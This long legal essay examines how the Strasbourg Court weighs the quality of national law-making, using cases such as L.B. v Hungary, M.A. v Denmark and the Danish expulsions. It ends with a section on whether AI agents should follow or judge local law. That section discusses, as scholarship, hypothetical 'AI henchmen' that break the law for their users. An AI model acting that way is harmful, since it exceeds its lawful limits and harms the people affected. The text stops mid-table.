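The result in *L.B.* is easier to defend as a ruling on the burden of proof. A state that restricts a right has to give relevant and sufficient reasons, and one of Hungary's main reasons was the factual claim that publishing these details would deter people from leaving their tax unpaid. The first list had been running for ten years by 2006, so parliament could have asked whether it worked. If nobody asked, the Court had to weigh an obvious loss of privacy against an untested benefit. But on that view Hungary could have saved the scheme with evidence gathered after 2006, whereas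 the Court concentrated on what parliament had considered when it passed the law.

The Court could also have ruled directly on the home addresses. Kūris could think of no legitimate aim that publishing them served. The tax authority already knew where L.B. lived, and potential business partners could be warned about him without being given his address. Kūris would have given states no latitude on this point, whatever their parliaments had debated. The government argued that an address distinguishes people with the same name, but two of the states surveyed published only the debtor's municipality, which would often be enough to tell them apart.

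Ní Chinnéide suggests that the Court could instead have faulted the scheme for its lack of safeguards. Judge Serghides, who agreed that there was a violation, thought parliament should either have defined the circumstances in which a debtor stays off the list or let the courts decide. A careful debate in 2006 would not by itself have helped someone who fell into debt through illness, but a right to explain this to an official or a judge might have.

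Either ruling would have made clear what Hungary should change. As things stand, parliament could pass the same law again after a better debate. Kūris thought this unlikely because it "would raise too many eyebrows". The dissenters named seven other countries that publish tax debtors' addresses and asked whether the Court would now examine the legislative history of each country's law. Ní Chinnéide (2023), in *L.B. v Hungary*, hopes that the Court will at least not extend the method to less borderline measures.

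A poor record is a good reason to withdraw deference and examine a rule strictly. It should decide the case on its own only if the state's justification depends on facts that nobody has investigated, the Court cannot establish those facts, and the state has had a fair chance to supply them.

### Where a record earns nothing

For some restrictions, a state earns no latitude however carefully its parliament deliberated. Article 3 is the clearest example, because its ban on torture cannot be weighed against public safety. In *M.A.* the Grand Chamber repeated that Article 3 remains absolute even when unusually large numbers of migrants are arriving.

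The same can be true of rights that a state may limit. Kūris gives the example of *Macatė v Lithuania* (2023), which concerned restrictions on a children's book depicting same-sex relationships. The Lithuanian legislature had debated the underlying law fully and frankly, but that debate could not justify the restrictions.

Sales thinks a state may also lose latitude if it interferes directly with the core of an especially important right, but judges disagree about where the core lies. In *L.B.*, Serghides thought that control over the publication of one's name and address was part of the core of private life. The majority called a home address "rather sensitive" but still gave Hungary wide latitude over the scheme. Anyone who argues that a restriction interferes with the core of a right therefore has to explain what would be left of the right if the restriction stood.

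### A parliament that deliberated and lost

Rules that bar individual assessment are the hardest to judge against this floor. The Court has accepted many of them, including the British advertising ban, but it rejected one in *M.A. v Denmark* even though the Danish authorities had considered Article 8 at length.

M.A., a Syrian doctor, received temporary protection in Denmark in June 2015. That November he applied for his wife of 25 years to join him. Earlier in 2015, Denmark had introduced a one-year wait for people with his status, and in February 2016 it extended the wait to three years. The authorities refused his application under the new rule and made their final decision in September 2016.

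The record behind this rule was good by most of the usual indicators. The preparatory notes to both amendments discussed at length whether the amendments complied with Article 8. The drafters pointed out that the separation would be temporary, that the Court had never ruled on such a waiting period, and that there would be exceptions, such as for someone who had been caring for a disabled spouse. They were also responding to a real problem, since asylum applications had risen from 7,557 in 2013 to 21,316 in 2015. Denmark's Supreme Court then applied the Strasbourg case law to M.A.'s situation and upheld the refusal.

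This record earned Denmark some latitude. The Grand Chamber accepted its reasons for controlling immigration and its distinction between temporary protection and refugee status, and saw no reason to question a wait of two years. It also acknowledged that the case law had given parliament no clear guidance. But it found a violation by sixteen votes to one. The Court called three years "by any standard a long time" to be separated from a wife who remained in a country where civilians faced arbitrary violence. The exceptions were so limited that M.A. had no real chance to argue for a shorter wait. As EU Migration Law Blog's *How long is too long?* points out, the Court also observed that reuniting families may help integration, one of the aims Denmark had given for delaying reunion.

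The Court also noted that parliament had not reconsidered the rule when applications fell to 6,266 in 2016 and 3,500 in 2017. This is a fair criticism of parliament, but it is only weak evidence against the decision on M.A. because, as the Danish Supreme Court had said, the fall could not change whether the refusal was justified in September 2016. Judge Mourou-Vikström, the only dissenter, objected that the majority's view of national migration policy was "almost prescriptive".

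In *Animal Defenders*, the Court held that strong general reasons for a rule reduce the importance of its effect on one applicant. *M.A.* suggests that this principle has a limit when the effect can be grave and varies widely from person to person. A three-year wait may be bearable for a couple who can meet in a safe country but disastrous for a couple who cannot. A legislature cannot fully weigh such a harm in advance, because how severe it is depends on facts that emerge only in the individual case.

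*Evans*, the frozen-embryo case, does not fit this explanation well, because the Court upheld an absolute rule that took away a woman's only chance of having a genetic child. The difference may be that an exception for Ms Evans would have overridden her former partner's wish not to become a father, while an exception for M.A. would only have required Denmark to grant one more residence permit.

### Two readings of the Swiss climate judgment

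In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen*, the strongest point in favour of the state's law-making process was a referendum. Sales and Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented in part, interpret the Court's treatment of it differently.

Sales treats the inconsistency between Switzerland's climate commitments and its laws as a formal defect. The defect narrowed the country's latitude, but voters could still choose another way to reach the goal.

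According to Sales, Eicke objected first that the Convention contains no right to a healthy environment and that the member states have consistently refused to add one. His second objection was that people might think the Court had treated the voters' decision in the referendum as the basis for a violation.

If Switzerland had abandoned its climate targets altogether, it would have been consistent but still in breach of Article 8, so inconsistency was not the whole problem. The Court held that Article 8 requires states to take measures to reduce emissions substantially, with a view to reaching net neutrality within about three decades. A state that consistently did nothing would violate that duty more plainly than Switzerland did. Sales explains how the Court identified the breach, but the duty is substantive, and Eicke's first objection is to the duty.

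His point about the referendum is weaker. The vote was a good reason to let Switzerland drop one set of measures, but a much poorer one for letting the authorities leave the gap unfilled, at least if the government was right that voters had not rejected the goal.

### Courts that strike down laws for how they were made

Some national courts can go further than the Strasbourg Court and invalidate a law because of how the legislature made it. The German and Israeli courts have done this in quite different ways.

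Germany's Hartz IV programme paid a single adult €345 a month. The German Federal Constitutional Court derives a right to a minimum income from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity and its commitment to a welfare state, but the constitution does not set an amount. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010), the court gave the legislature latitude over the amount but required it to assess all necessary spending realistically, through a transparent procedure, with reliable figures and plausible methods.

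The court found the benefits unconstitutional mainly because the statistical groundwork was missing, as Egidy explains in *The Fundamental Right to the Guarantee of a Subsistence Minimum*. The adult rate had at least started from a survey of what poorer households earned and spent, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*. JURIST's *Germany court rules welfare law unconstitutional* (2010) gives the children's rates as €207 and €276, depending on age. These are exactly 60% and 80% of the adult rate, and nobody can work out what a child needs by taking a percentage of an adult's benefit.

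Annulling the provisions immediately would have left claimants with nothing, so the Federal Constitutional Court kept them in force and gave the legislature until the end of 2010 to replace them. A Berlin court later questioned the new benefits too, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2014) upheld them.

In August 2017 Israel's High Court of Justice annulled a tax by four votes to one, without deciding whether the law violated any right. The tax, part of a budget law, was 1% on the apartments of people who owned three or more, with two apartments exempt. According to Versa's *Quintinsky v. Knesset (summary)* (2017), the finance committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, received an updated draft only as its last session on the tax began. Members then had to discuss it in the middle of the night, after long debates on other subjects, while others pressed them to hurry.

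Justice Sohlberg held that Knesset members must have a real opportunity to form a view on a bill, even if only a minimal one. He judged this by factors such as the length of the debate relative to the bill's complexity, the time members had with the text, and the factual information that came with it. He did not ask whether members had used the opportunity well, and the opposition's walkout gave no grounds for intervention. The Knesset could resume from the committee stage and pass the same tax. *Kahlon to re-legislate third apartment tax after High Court blow* (Harkov, 2017) reports that the finance minister announced the day after the ruling that he would try.

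This was the first time the court had invalidated a law for defects in the legislative process, as *Quantinsky v. the Knesset in the Matter of the Third Apartment Tax* notes. I-CONnect's *In Wake of Controversial Enactment Process of Trump's Tax Bill* welcomes the ruling as a novel answer to rushed omnibus laws, which bundle many subjects into one bill. Justice Mazuz dissented, pointing out that the proposal had been public for months and that the committee had discussed it in two sessions, lasting about two and a half hours and about eight hours. He agreed that nobody should be proud of this process, but thought the court had moved from protecting the rules of procedure to judging the quality of the debate. He found no counterpart to the ruling in the United States, England, Canada or Germany. In the German benefits case, the judges examined a calculation rather than the pace of a debate,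 so it is not really a counterpart.

| | What the legislature must do | Consequence if it does not | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, in *L.B.* | Weigh the right before restricting it | A violation, which the state decides how to remedy | Parliaments have a reason to consider the right | The applicant never learns whether the rule was proportionate |
| Germany, 2010 | Work out the benefit from reliable figures by a plausible method | The law is unconstitutional but can stay in force until a deadline | Judges can protect a right to an amount they cannot set themselves | Officials choose the amount first and then find a method that produces it |
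| Israel, 2017 | Give members a real chance to form a view | The law is void, and parliament resumes at the stage where the defect occurred | Opposition members get a hearing, and the court need not judge the law's content | The court supervises parliament's timetable, and the same majority passes the same law |

The German approach is the most convincing of the three because the required process is closely tied to the right. A claimant is entitled to what she needs to live on, and an honest calculation is the best available way to find out how much that is. An Israeli apartment owner gains much less from having a finance committee consider the tax when its members are rested, since the tax may come back unchanged. If the Knesset passed it again, the court would have to decide the petitioners' other argument, that the content of the tax was unconstitutional. Similarly, if Hungary held a proper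 debate and kept its list, the Strasbourg Court would have to decide whether the public needs to know where a tax debtor lives.

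## How the method goes wrong

After *L.B. v Hungary*, a government that wants to publish people's personal data knows which considerations the Strasbourg Court will look for in the preparatory papers. Its officials can lengthen those papers by investigating each consideration, or just by writing a paragraph about each and leaving the bill as it was.

### Staged deliberation

Authorities can stage a debate or consultation to win deference when it has no real chance of changing their decision. De Londras warned the Court's judges about this in 2024. In her view, neither a long parliamentary discussion of the Convention nor "performative engagement" with the case law by national courts should be enough to earn deference. She would ask whether the authorities engaged with the Convention accurately and in good faith, and whether their decision resulted from that engagement.

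It is hard to judge from a transcript whether a review was carried out in good faith, but a staged review can leave signs. Ministers may announce the result before the consultation closes. The papers may go through the Court's criteria one by one without any facts about the people affected, or record objections that nobody answers. An unchanged bill is only weak evidence of staging. Britain's ban on political advertising was unchanged after almost five years of review, but ministers had told Parliament that they might lose at the Court and had explained why they rejected the main alternative.

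Cumper and Lewis see a real risk of "symbolic debates" but give no example, which is not surprising, since a successfully staged debate would look like a good record. They also cite the legal scholar Aruna Sathanapally on a different problem. Even sincere members of parliament may spend their time predicting what judges will decide instead of asking what the right requires. Parts of the British advertising record fit this description, because the Joint Committee's last report dwelt on the government's chances in court.

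National courts can also start from what Strasbourg will accept and work backwards to a decision. *Reverse strategic litigation by governments* describes governments as "doctrinal entrepreneurs" that learn to defend migration control in the language of human rights. On 12 November 2024, the European Court of Human Rights (2024) accepted Denmark's expulsion of a foreigner with a Danish partner. Denmark had chosen a twelve-year re-entry ban because a longer one would "for certain" breach Article 8. It may have been applying the case law faithfully, or looking for the harshest order that Strasbourg would tolerate.

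A defender of the method can reply that the motive hardly matters, since the man got a shorter ban. That reply is good where the case law sets a definite limit and the Court checks a measure's actual effect as well as its label. On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights (2024) ruled for another settled migrant, Zana Sharafane, whose six-year ban was permanent in practice. The reply is weaker for parliaments, because a staged debate may produce no concession.

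### Minorities without votes or allies

In *S.A.S. v France*, the Court accepted the ban on face coverings as a "choice of society". Cumper and Lewis object that the debates behind the French ban and a similar Belgian one did not take into account the views of women who wear the veil. Ní Chinnéide (2023), commenting on the later case of *Otite v the United Kingdom*, recalls that the applicant and outside organisations in *S.A.S.* had told the judges about Islamophobic remarks in the French debate. They had also cited research finding that the ban excluded these women from society instead of integrating them.

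The Court nevertheless upheld the Belgian ban in 2017, in *Belcacemi and Oussar* and in *Dakir*. It praised a process that had lasted several years and included a wide parliamentary debate and a thorough examination by Belgium's Constitutional Court. A reader can test such praise by comparing the people the authorities heard with the people the rule restricts.

Giving participation more weight in the grade would deal with exclusion, but it would not help a minority that parliament hears at length and then outvotes, because such a group has no complaint about the process. Foreigners facing expulsion and convicted prisoners may have no vote to bargain with. De Londras argues that even the most robust legislative process marginalises somebody.

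Robert Spano defends process-based review, but in a concurring opinion in *Dakir*, joined by Judge Karakaş, he conceded that a balancing of interests in parliament does not give states a free hand. Courts must still find out, if they can, whether a popular measure comes from hostility to a group or its beliefs. He added that depriving someone of her liberty for wearing a veil would carry a strong presumption of disproportionality. This further check is a good one, but it requires judges to examine the motives in the debate as well as its thoroughness, and to look at the law's effects even if the debate seems respectable.

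### A lighter check for trusted states

De Londras fears that the Court will take a "hands off" approach to countries with a good reputation. She connects this with what the legal scholar Başak Çalı calls "variable geometry" in human rights protection, where the standard of review varies from state to state. Judges might rely on general assumptions about a country's institutions instead of examining what those institutions did.

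Spano has suggested that the Court may still need to supervise states more closely if they do not respect the rule of law, lack impartial courts, oppress political opponents or disguise prejudice against vulnerable groups. This makes sense if process counts as evidence, since a judgment by judges who fear the government is weak evidence of whether a restriction is justified. But the Court should decide whether to trust each national court or parliament separately, because a constitutional court can be independent and reliable even where parliament is weak, and officials in a well-regarded country may not have studied the problem.

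The Court seems to have applied the method inconsistently to prisoner voting. In *Scoppola v Italy (No 3)* (2012), it upheld a law under which people sentenced to five years or more lost the vote permanently, while those sentenced to less than three years kept it. The judgment did not discuss whether Italy's parliament had debated the matter. Judge Björgvinsson, the only dissenter, pointed out that nobody had shown that the legislature had assessed proportionality, although the lack of an assessment had counted against the United Kingdom in *Hirst*.

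The Court also treats long acceptance of a law in different ways. In a 2014 case about secondary strikes, it took the British ban's survival through twenty years and two changes of government as a sign of democratic consensus. It gave no such weight to the survival of Britain's prisoner voting ban since 1870. Russia's ban on prisoner voting was part of a constitution that citizens had approved in a nationwide vote in 1993, after public debate. In *Anchugov and Gladkov v Russia* (2013), the Court replied that Russia had produced no material showing that anyone had weighed the competing interests.

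Defenders can explain much of this by the subject of each case. The Court usually gives states wide latitude on social and economic policy, which includes strikes, and Italy's law at least distinguished between long and short sentences. These explanations are plausible, but they rely on the substance of the laws rather than on how they were made. If the Italian law survived because of its content, it is unclear how much the missing debate mattered in *Hirst*.

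Favouritism towards western states does not fully explain the pattern. Patricia Popelier and Catherine Van de Heyning, whom Cumper and Lewis cite, suspect that the Court uses procedural review selectively to calm openly critical governments, particularly the British one. That would also be unequal treatment, based on whether a government criticises the Court.

### Five Danish expulsions

The Court applies its criteria most regularly when a state expels a settled migrant after a criminal conviction. In *Üner v the Netherlands*, the Grand Chamber told national courts to consider, among other things, the seriousness of the offence, the length of the person's stay, the interests of any children, and the person's ties with the host and destination countries. If national courts consider these factors properly, the Court needs strong reasons to disagree with them.

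On 5 September 2023 the Court decided four such cases against Denmark, ruling for the state in two and against it in two. All four men had arrived as children. The table also includes *Avci v Denmark* (2021), about a man born in Denmark, which Strasbourg Observers (2022) criticises as a sign of "check-box" adjudication.

| Case | Main offences | Earlier suspended expulsion order | Re-entry ban | Result |
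|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Noorzae* | Cannabis for distribution, violence, attempted threats | No | 12 years | Violation |
| *Sharifi* | Repeated violence, two shotguns for illegal sale | No | 12 years | Violation |
| *Goma* | Rape | Yes | Permanent | No violation |
| *Al-Masudi* | Drugs, aggravated violence, a sawn-off shotgun | Yes | Permanent | No violation |
| *Avci* | Serious drug offences, with a four-year sentence | No, according to the applicant | Permanent | No violation, three judges dissenting |

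Ní Chinnéide (2023), in *The Expulsion of Migrants*, finds that the September cases differed mainly in how serious the offences were and whether the man had already received a real warning that Denmark might expel him. A warning is not among the *Üner* criteria, so a national court could apply every criterion and still miss something that mattered a great deal in Strasbourg. *Avci* does not fit the pattern neatly, because the applicant lost even though he said he had never received a conditional expulsion order.

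The dissenters in *Avci* complained that neither the Danish court nor the majority had assessed whether a permanent ban was proportionate. They also could not distinguish the case from *Abdi v Denmark*, which the applicant won the same year on strikingly similar facts. In *Al-Masudi*, the Strasbourg court did not refer to the best interests of the applicant's child, although this is one of its own criteria. He had never lived with the child, so the outcome might well have been the same, but the court should apply the criteria it asks national courts to apply.

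The two rulings against Denmark are easier to defend than they first appear. In both, the Court accepted that the Danish courts had thoroughly examined the relevant criteria, but it also gave reasons for disagreeing with the outcome. A state needs "very serious reasons" to expel someone who has lawfully spent most of his childhood there, and careful reasoning does not lower that requirement. *Noorzae v. Denmark* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) cites the fairly lenient sentence, the lack of warnings and the man's virtually non-existent ties with his country of origin. *Sharifi v. Denmark* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) adds that a shorter ban had not been explored, which is partly a fault in the process.

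These judgments show that the Court can still reject a well-reasoned decision, but they are less helpful to a state or an applicant trying to predict the next case. The clearest warning sign is a judgment in which the Court praises the national analysis and then rejects its conclusion without identifying an error or a separate threshold that the state failed to meet.

### Flawed process, same result

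Junior Otite, a Nigerian national, moved to the United Kingdom at 31 as the husband of a settled resident. His wife and three children are British. In 2014 a court convicted him of two counts of conspiracy connected with a workshop that produced documents for fraud, and sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. Under the British immigration rules, someone with a sentence of four years or more could resist deportation on family grounds only in "very compelling circumstances".

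The Upper Tribunal upheld his deportation by applying that test. In *Otite v United Kingdom* (2022), the Strasbourg Court found that the tribunal had not balanced the interests as the Court's case law required. It therefore did not defer to the tribunal, but weighed the interests itself and found no violation, by five votes to two. Ní Chinnéide argues that it should have found a violation and left the British authorities to decide again. If a state can win despite a defective process, it has less reason to improve that process.

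The tribunal had not considered what life in Nigeria would be like for the family, because it thought they were unlikely to move there. The Court was right to look harder because of this flaw without treating it as a violation in itself, but its own examination was unconvincing. It relied partly on the absence of evidence that the family could not live in Nigeria. It should not have counted that absence in the state's favour when the tribunal had never investigated the question.

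*Tergek v Türkiye* (2025) is a clearer failure. A prisoner had been convicted of belonging to an organisation that Türkiye considers terrorist. His wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet, which he said were exercises for his injured ankle and material for his course in real-estate management. The prison gave him her handwritten note and four pictures but withheld the printouts without addressing their content. Its general practice was to refuse prisoners all internet printouts and photocopies.

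In *Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a prison's refusal to give a prisoner printed material, with three of the seven judges dissenting. The Court accepted that checking large volumes of paper could overwhelm staff. It also credited Türkiye's Constitutional Court with a detailed assessment of the competing interests, made in a 2018 decision about photocopied books. The passages quoted from that decision take up three paragraphs and rely on the burden of inspection and possible copyright problems. They do not consider how much information a total ban keeps from prisoners.

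In *Procedural and substantive deference*, Ní Chinnéide (2025) observes that the Strasbourg majority did not examine parliament's review either, even though the prison legislation does not mention printouts. She also doubts that a printed diagram of an exercise is harder to check than a hand-drawn one. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts the case with *Jankovskis v Lithuania*, which the state lost because its authorities refused a prisoner access to online educational material without attempting an individual review.

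The Court was also inconsistent about the other ways of obtaining publications. When deciding whether to hear the complaint, it called the prison library irrelevant to the loss of these particular documents, but it later counted these alternatives in the state's favour. Prisons have limited staff, and a general rule may be sensible if the volume of post is unmanageable. But the Court could have asked for evidence of that volume, or asked why a rule limited to high-risk prisoners would not work.

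### Has the Court become more deferential?

Individual cases cannot show how common these failures are. The sociologist of law Mikael Rask Madsen (2018) found signs that the Court gave states more discretion after the Brighton Declaration of 2012, in which governments called for more emphasis on subsidiarity. Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten (2020) found that the Court became more restrained mainly in cases against established democracies, which fits Çalı's concern.

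Changes in the share of cases that states lose are hard to interpret. States may win more often because the judges defer more, because national courts apply the Convention better, or because weaker complaints reach Strasbourg. A convincing test of process-based review would compare similar restrictions that followed good and bad deliberation. Someone would first have to grade the records of that deliberation without knowing how the Court ruled.

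The available figures on migration have the same limitation. *How strict is the European Court of Human Rights in migration cases?* (Desmet, Sevrin and Spijkerboer, 2026) reports, using the Court's data, that fewer than 2% of complaints over ten years concerned migration and that the Court found a violation in only 6% of those. Thym thinks such figures show only part of the Court's influence, because national courts apply older Strasbourg judgments every day.

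Ní Chinnéide searched the Court's database in October 2023 and found 63 judgments on expulsion under Article 8. The Court found no violation in most of them. Eleven were in cases against Denmark, all since 2018, and by her count Denmark lost three. She searched by keyword and seems to have missed *Savran v Denmark* (2021), another Danish loss, so the totals are approximate.

Desmet and colleagues also trace changes in the law on group expulsions. In 2002 the Court required an individual assessment before a group expulsion. By 2016 it was enough that each person had a chance to object, and in 2020 the Court accepted expelling people without individual assessment if they had crossed a border in a group while a legal route was open to them. They make a good case that the Court shifted in favour of states. But the Court was not rewarding better process, since it required less process than before.

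There is even less evidence that parliaments deliberate better because the Court rewards them. Cumper and Lewis point out that the British Parliament examined its advertising ban so closely because Switzerland had just lost *VgT*, a case in which the Court gave no weight to parliamentary debate. Fear of losing on the law's content therefore prompted the scrutiny that now looks like a success for the incentive. Nobody seems to have compared debates on rights-restricting bills with debates on other bills, before and after 2013, to see whether the promise of latitude made a difference.

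Belgium offers some evidence about officials. In 2025 it carried out 2,650 forced removals, and its migration court suspended 39 return decisions in urgent proceedings. Desmet and colleagues analysed 36 of the suspensions and found that the court usually acted because officials had been careless or incomplete in investigating how deportation would affect the person's health, safety or family life. A procedural duty can evidently stop a poorly prepared decision. These figures do not show whether the next decision was better, or whether the same happens in other countries.

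### Political pressure from Brighton to Chișinău

The Court developed this method while governments were telling it to interfere less. Cumper and Lewis trace the Brighton Declaration to complaints of judicial overreach, especially from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Hungary and Denmark. The declaration led to Protocol No. 15.

The complaints returned over migration. In May 2025 nine heads of state or government, led by Italy and Denmark, published an open letter arguing, in Gauci's summary, that the Court had stretched the Convention beyond its original intentions and was protecting the "wrong people". In December, 27 states issued a joint statement calling for a rebalancing of rights. The Council of Europe then took over the drafting, and all 46 member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration by consensus on 15 May 2026.

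The declaration would not score well if it were judged, as legislation is, by how carefully it was made. The Council of Europe's *Possible issues for inclusion in a political declaration* (2026) shows that the drafting committee, whose mandate followed the December conference, had only until 22 March to report. Speakers on Gauci's panel described a rushed process with little involvement from civil society, national human rights institutions or the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights.

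The declaration is less hostile to the Court than the 2025 letter. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation in immigration and asylum* reproduces the text, in which the states support the Court's independence and restate the strong reasons rule. When the Court overrides national judges, the states also want it to show that it understands national legal traditions, including how far the length of a sentence reflects the seriousness of the offence. This reads like a response to judgments such as *Noorzae* and *Sharifi*, in which a lenient sentence counted against expulsion.

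De Londras predicted that retreating from substantive review would be a "false economy", because the Court's harshest critics object to any outside body deciding these questions. The 2025 letter supports her, since it came after years in which the Court had become more restrained on migration. Thym, by contrast, thinks a modest rebalancing might prevent a clash that destroys the Convention system, and he considers a British withdrawal a real possibility. Even if he is right about the politics, a judge who defers to avoid such a clash should not attribute the decision to the quality of national deliberation.

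### Can a legislature fix the balance in advance?

Paragraph 21 of the Chișinău Declaration encourages states "to develop and clarify domestic frameworks" for applying Convention rights in expulsion and extradition cases. Thym reads this as probably a call for legislation. Parliament would decide in general terms when public safety outweighs family life, leaving judges little or no room to consider the individual. Denmark's parliament recently adopted a law on automatic expulsion, and in May 2026 the British government announced legislation to narrow the use of Article 8 in expulsion cases. Thym expects such laws to have less effect in Italy or Austria, where constitutional courts review legislation more firmly.

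*Animal Defenders* and *Evans* give these governments some support, because in both cases the Court accepted a rule without individual exceptions. Cumper and Lewis find it ironic that the less attention a law pays to individual circumstances, the more the Court relies on the parliamentary debate and the less it examines those circumstances itself. If the Court extended this approach to expulsion, one good debate could replace the hearing in every later case.

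The case law on expulsion supports the opposite conclusion. Most of the *Üner* criteria concern facts that a legislature cannot know in advance, such as whether a man arrived at the age of two or thirty-one and whether his children depend on him. The effects of expulsion can vary at least as much as those of the three-year wait for family reunification that the Court rejected in *M.A. v Denmark*, and expulsion may be permanent.

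Automatic expulsion would also undermine the claim to deference. In paragraph 55 of the declaration, the states accept that process-based review "depends upon domestic courts articulating clearly" how Convention standards apply to the facts of a case. A judge who has no power to consider those facts cannot do this. Commenting on the December statement, Desmet and colleagues similarly argue that if national judges examine cases less closely, the Strasbourg Court will have to examine them more closely.

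Thym thought the Grand Chamber cases on pushbacks might be the first test of the declaration. But he expected them to depend on what Article 3 requires, so they are a poor guide to how far a legislature may settle the balance under Article 8.

Parliament can still say how seriously the country regards particular crimes, or create a presumption of expulsion above a certain sentence, without abolishing individual assessment. The Strasbourg Court has accepted that the British framework applied in *Otite*, with its exception for very compelling circumstances, need not prevent a fair balance. But the exception has to be wide enough to cover people with strong claims, and the national judge has to apply the Convention criteria as well as the statutory test. If a law meets those conditions, the weight it gives to crime and public safety may deserve some latitude, but the decision to expel a particular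 person still has to rest on that person's circumstances.

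## Should an AI system judge how local rules were made?

Suppose the Danish immigration service used an AI system to prepare orders under the country's new law on automatic expulsion. The system could read the statute, the preparatory papers and every speech in the debate within minutes. It is harder to say whether the quality of the debate should change what the system does.

Lawyers and computer scientists have begun to write about how far AI systems should follow the law. Several base their answer partly on how democracies make law, but they mostly ask whether a country's institutions are legitimate in general, and rarely whether its parliament made a particular law carefully.

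### The argument from democratic law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that companies should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users ask for them. They define an agent as a system that can do anything on a computer that a skilled person can. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever doing so benefits those users. They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work, because immunity rules often make it hard to sue the state or its officials afterwards. They do not insist that an agent obey every law perfectly.

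Developers could instead give agents ethical principles of their own choosing. O'Keefe and colleagues object that developers are a narrow group whose values many users do not share. They cite the anger in early 2024 when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. They argue that in a republic, law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". They point to the American Constitution, under which a bill must pass bodies with different electorates, and to independent judges who can review the resulting law.

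This argument depends on the words "in a republic". It holds that an AI system's rules should come from the legislature rather than the developer because the legislature answers to voters. Under a military government, nobody elected the lawmakers or the developer. Some of the other reasons given for preferring law still apply there, since a decree may be clearer than an ethical maxim and everyone may know where to find the official text. The point that law has procedures for settling disputes is much weaker if the courts cannot rule against the government.

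*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains the distinction in political science between input and output legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy when the people who made them hold power through elections, and output legitimacy when they solve a real problem. A traffic code issued by unelected rulers has little input legitimacy but may have plenty of output legitimacy, since drivers need a common rule whoever writes it. A decree against insulting those rulers has neither. An AI system that follows law because law is legitimate therefore has no reason to treat all of an undemocratic state's laws alike.

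The argument gives no similar reason to distinguish between two laws from the same democracy. In it, as in Waldron's, a law's authority comes from the elected institutions that made it, so a statute that parliament rushed through at night has the same standing as one that took five years. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask which laws an agent should have to follow, but they sort laws by importance, from murder to jaywalking.

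They come closer to a process test when they discuss unclear law, where they suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule. In the 46 Convention states, that would sometimes mean predicting how the Strasbourg Court would treat a legislative record. The agent would then be applying a standard that the states had accepted, which is an advantage over one invented by a company. But the Court has been inconsistent in its use of legislative records, so the prediction would often be unreliable. It would also depend on the choice of court, because the Strasbourg Court may count a poor debate against a statute but a British court may not.

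### Who has proposed a process test?

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey attempts to design AI systems that operate in line with legal rules, principles and methods. They want systems to follow rules that come from legitimate institutions and processes. They describe processes in which legislators balance competing interests, the public can take part, and officials have to give reasons, which are much the same things a reader of a legislative record looks for.

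Kolt and colleagues use these features to explain why law in general is a better guide than principles written by a company. They also hedge, writing that law-making is open and accountable "at least in principle". They do not propose a process test, which would check whether a particular parliament had lived up to that description, but someone else could build one from their criteria.

Kolt and colleagues argue that an AI system should clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, whatever their origin. They are less sure about a tax that takes money from most of the population, or one that mainly harms a minority too weak to fight it through democratic politics, and they leave both cases open. Ely's theory is concerned with the second case, and it distinguishes the two taxes because a majority can vote out the government that taxes it.

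One option is to have AI systems follow international human rights where national law violates them. This would still raise the question of how a law was made, as well as what it says, because many of those rights allow restrictions. A system that applied Articles 8 to 11 of the Convention would have to decide whether a local restriction was proportionate, and how far to trust the national authorities' view that it was. The Strasbourg Court developed its review of law-making to deal with that question.

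*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers AI agents that outperform people at most intellectual work. It does not propose a process test either, but it describes governments using AI to draft legislation, which would make such a test harder to run. A Brazilian city did this in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally. If officials also use AI to write impact assessments and summarise consultations, one copy of a model may end up assessing what another copy wrote. A long and orderly record used to take officials months to produce, so it was some evidence of effort. When a ministry can produce one in an afternoon, staging deliberation takes much less work and the record is weaker evidence.

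Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise a Cambridge meeting of more than forty scholars. The report repeats the claim that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles from outside the law. It lists many criticisms of law-following AI but contains no proposal to grade how legislatures work.

### What developers tell their systems about the law

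Developers already give their systems written guidance on legality. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, the 2025 text requires compliance with applicable laws and ranks competing instructions in a "chain of command".

Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude has changed more. The first version of Claude's constitution, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues report that the revised version, dated January 2026, does not incorporate legal texts in this way. Kolt adds that it does not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints", and that Anthropic does not intend the word "constitution" to suggest a rigid legal document.

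A company can give law considerable weight without making it an absolute limit, so this is not evidence that Anthropic wants Claude to pick and choose among laws. Neither account describes a rule for separating well-made local laws from badly made ones. But if legality is not an absolute limit, the system will sometimes have to use judgment when a law conflicts with something else its developer values.

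Kolt would like governments to require clearer instructions. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that every AI model could in principle be required to have a constitution with a special section that takes precedence. Kolt suggests that law could be that section. The drafters would still have to specify whose law applies, and a government that wrote the section would be unlikely to ask AI systems to judge how carefully its own parliament made its laws.

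Companies can also be criticized for how they write these documents. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers often choose their principles out of public view and with too little public input. Five Anthropic employees and several Claude models are among those who wrote Claude's revised constitution, according to Kolt. Scholars who ask whether a parliament heard the people affected by a law could ask Anthropic the same question, and a company that faulted a legislature for poor consultation should expect to be asked.

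### How far the comparison with the Strasbourg Court holds

| | Strasbourg Court | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to judge | A treaty between 46 states | A private company's decision about its product |
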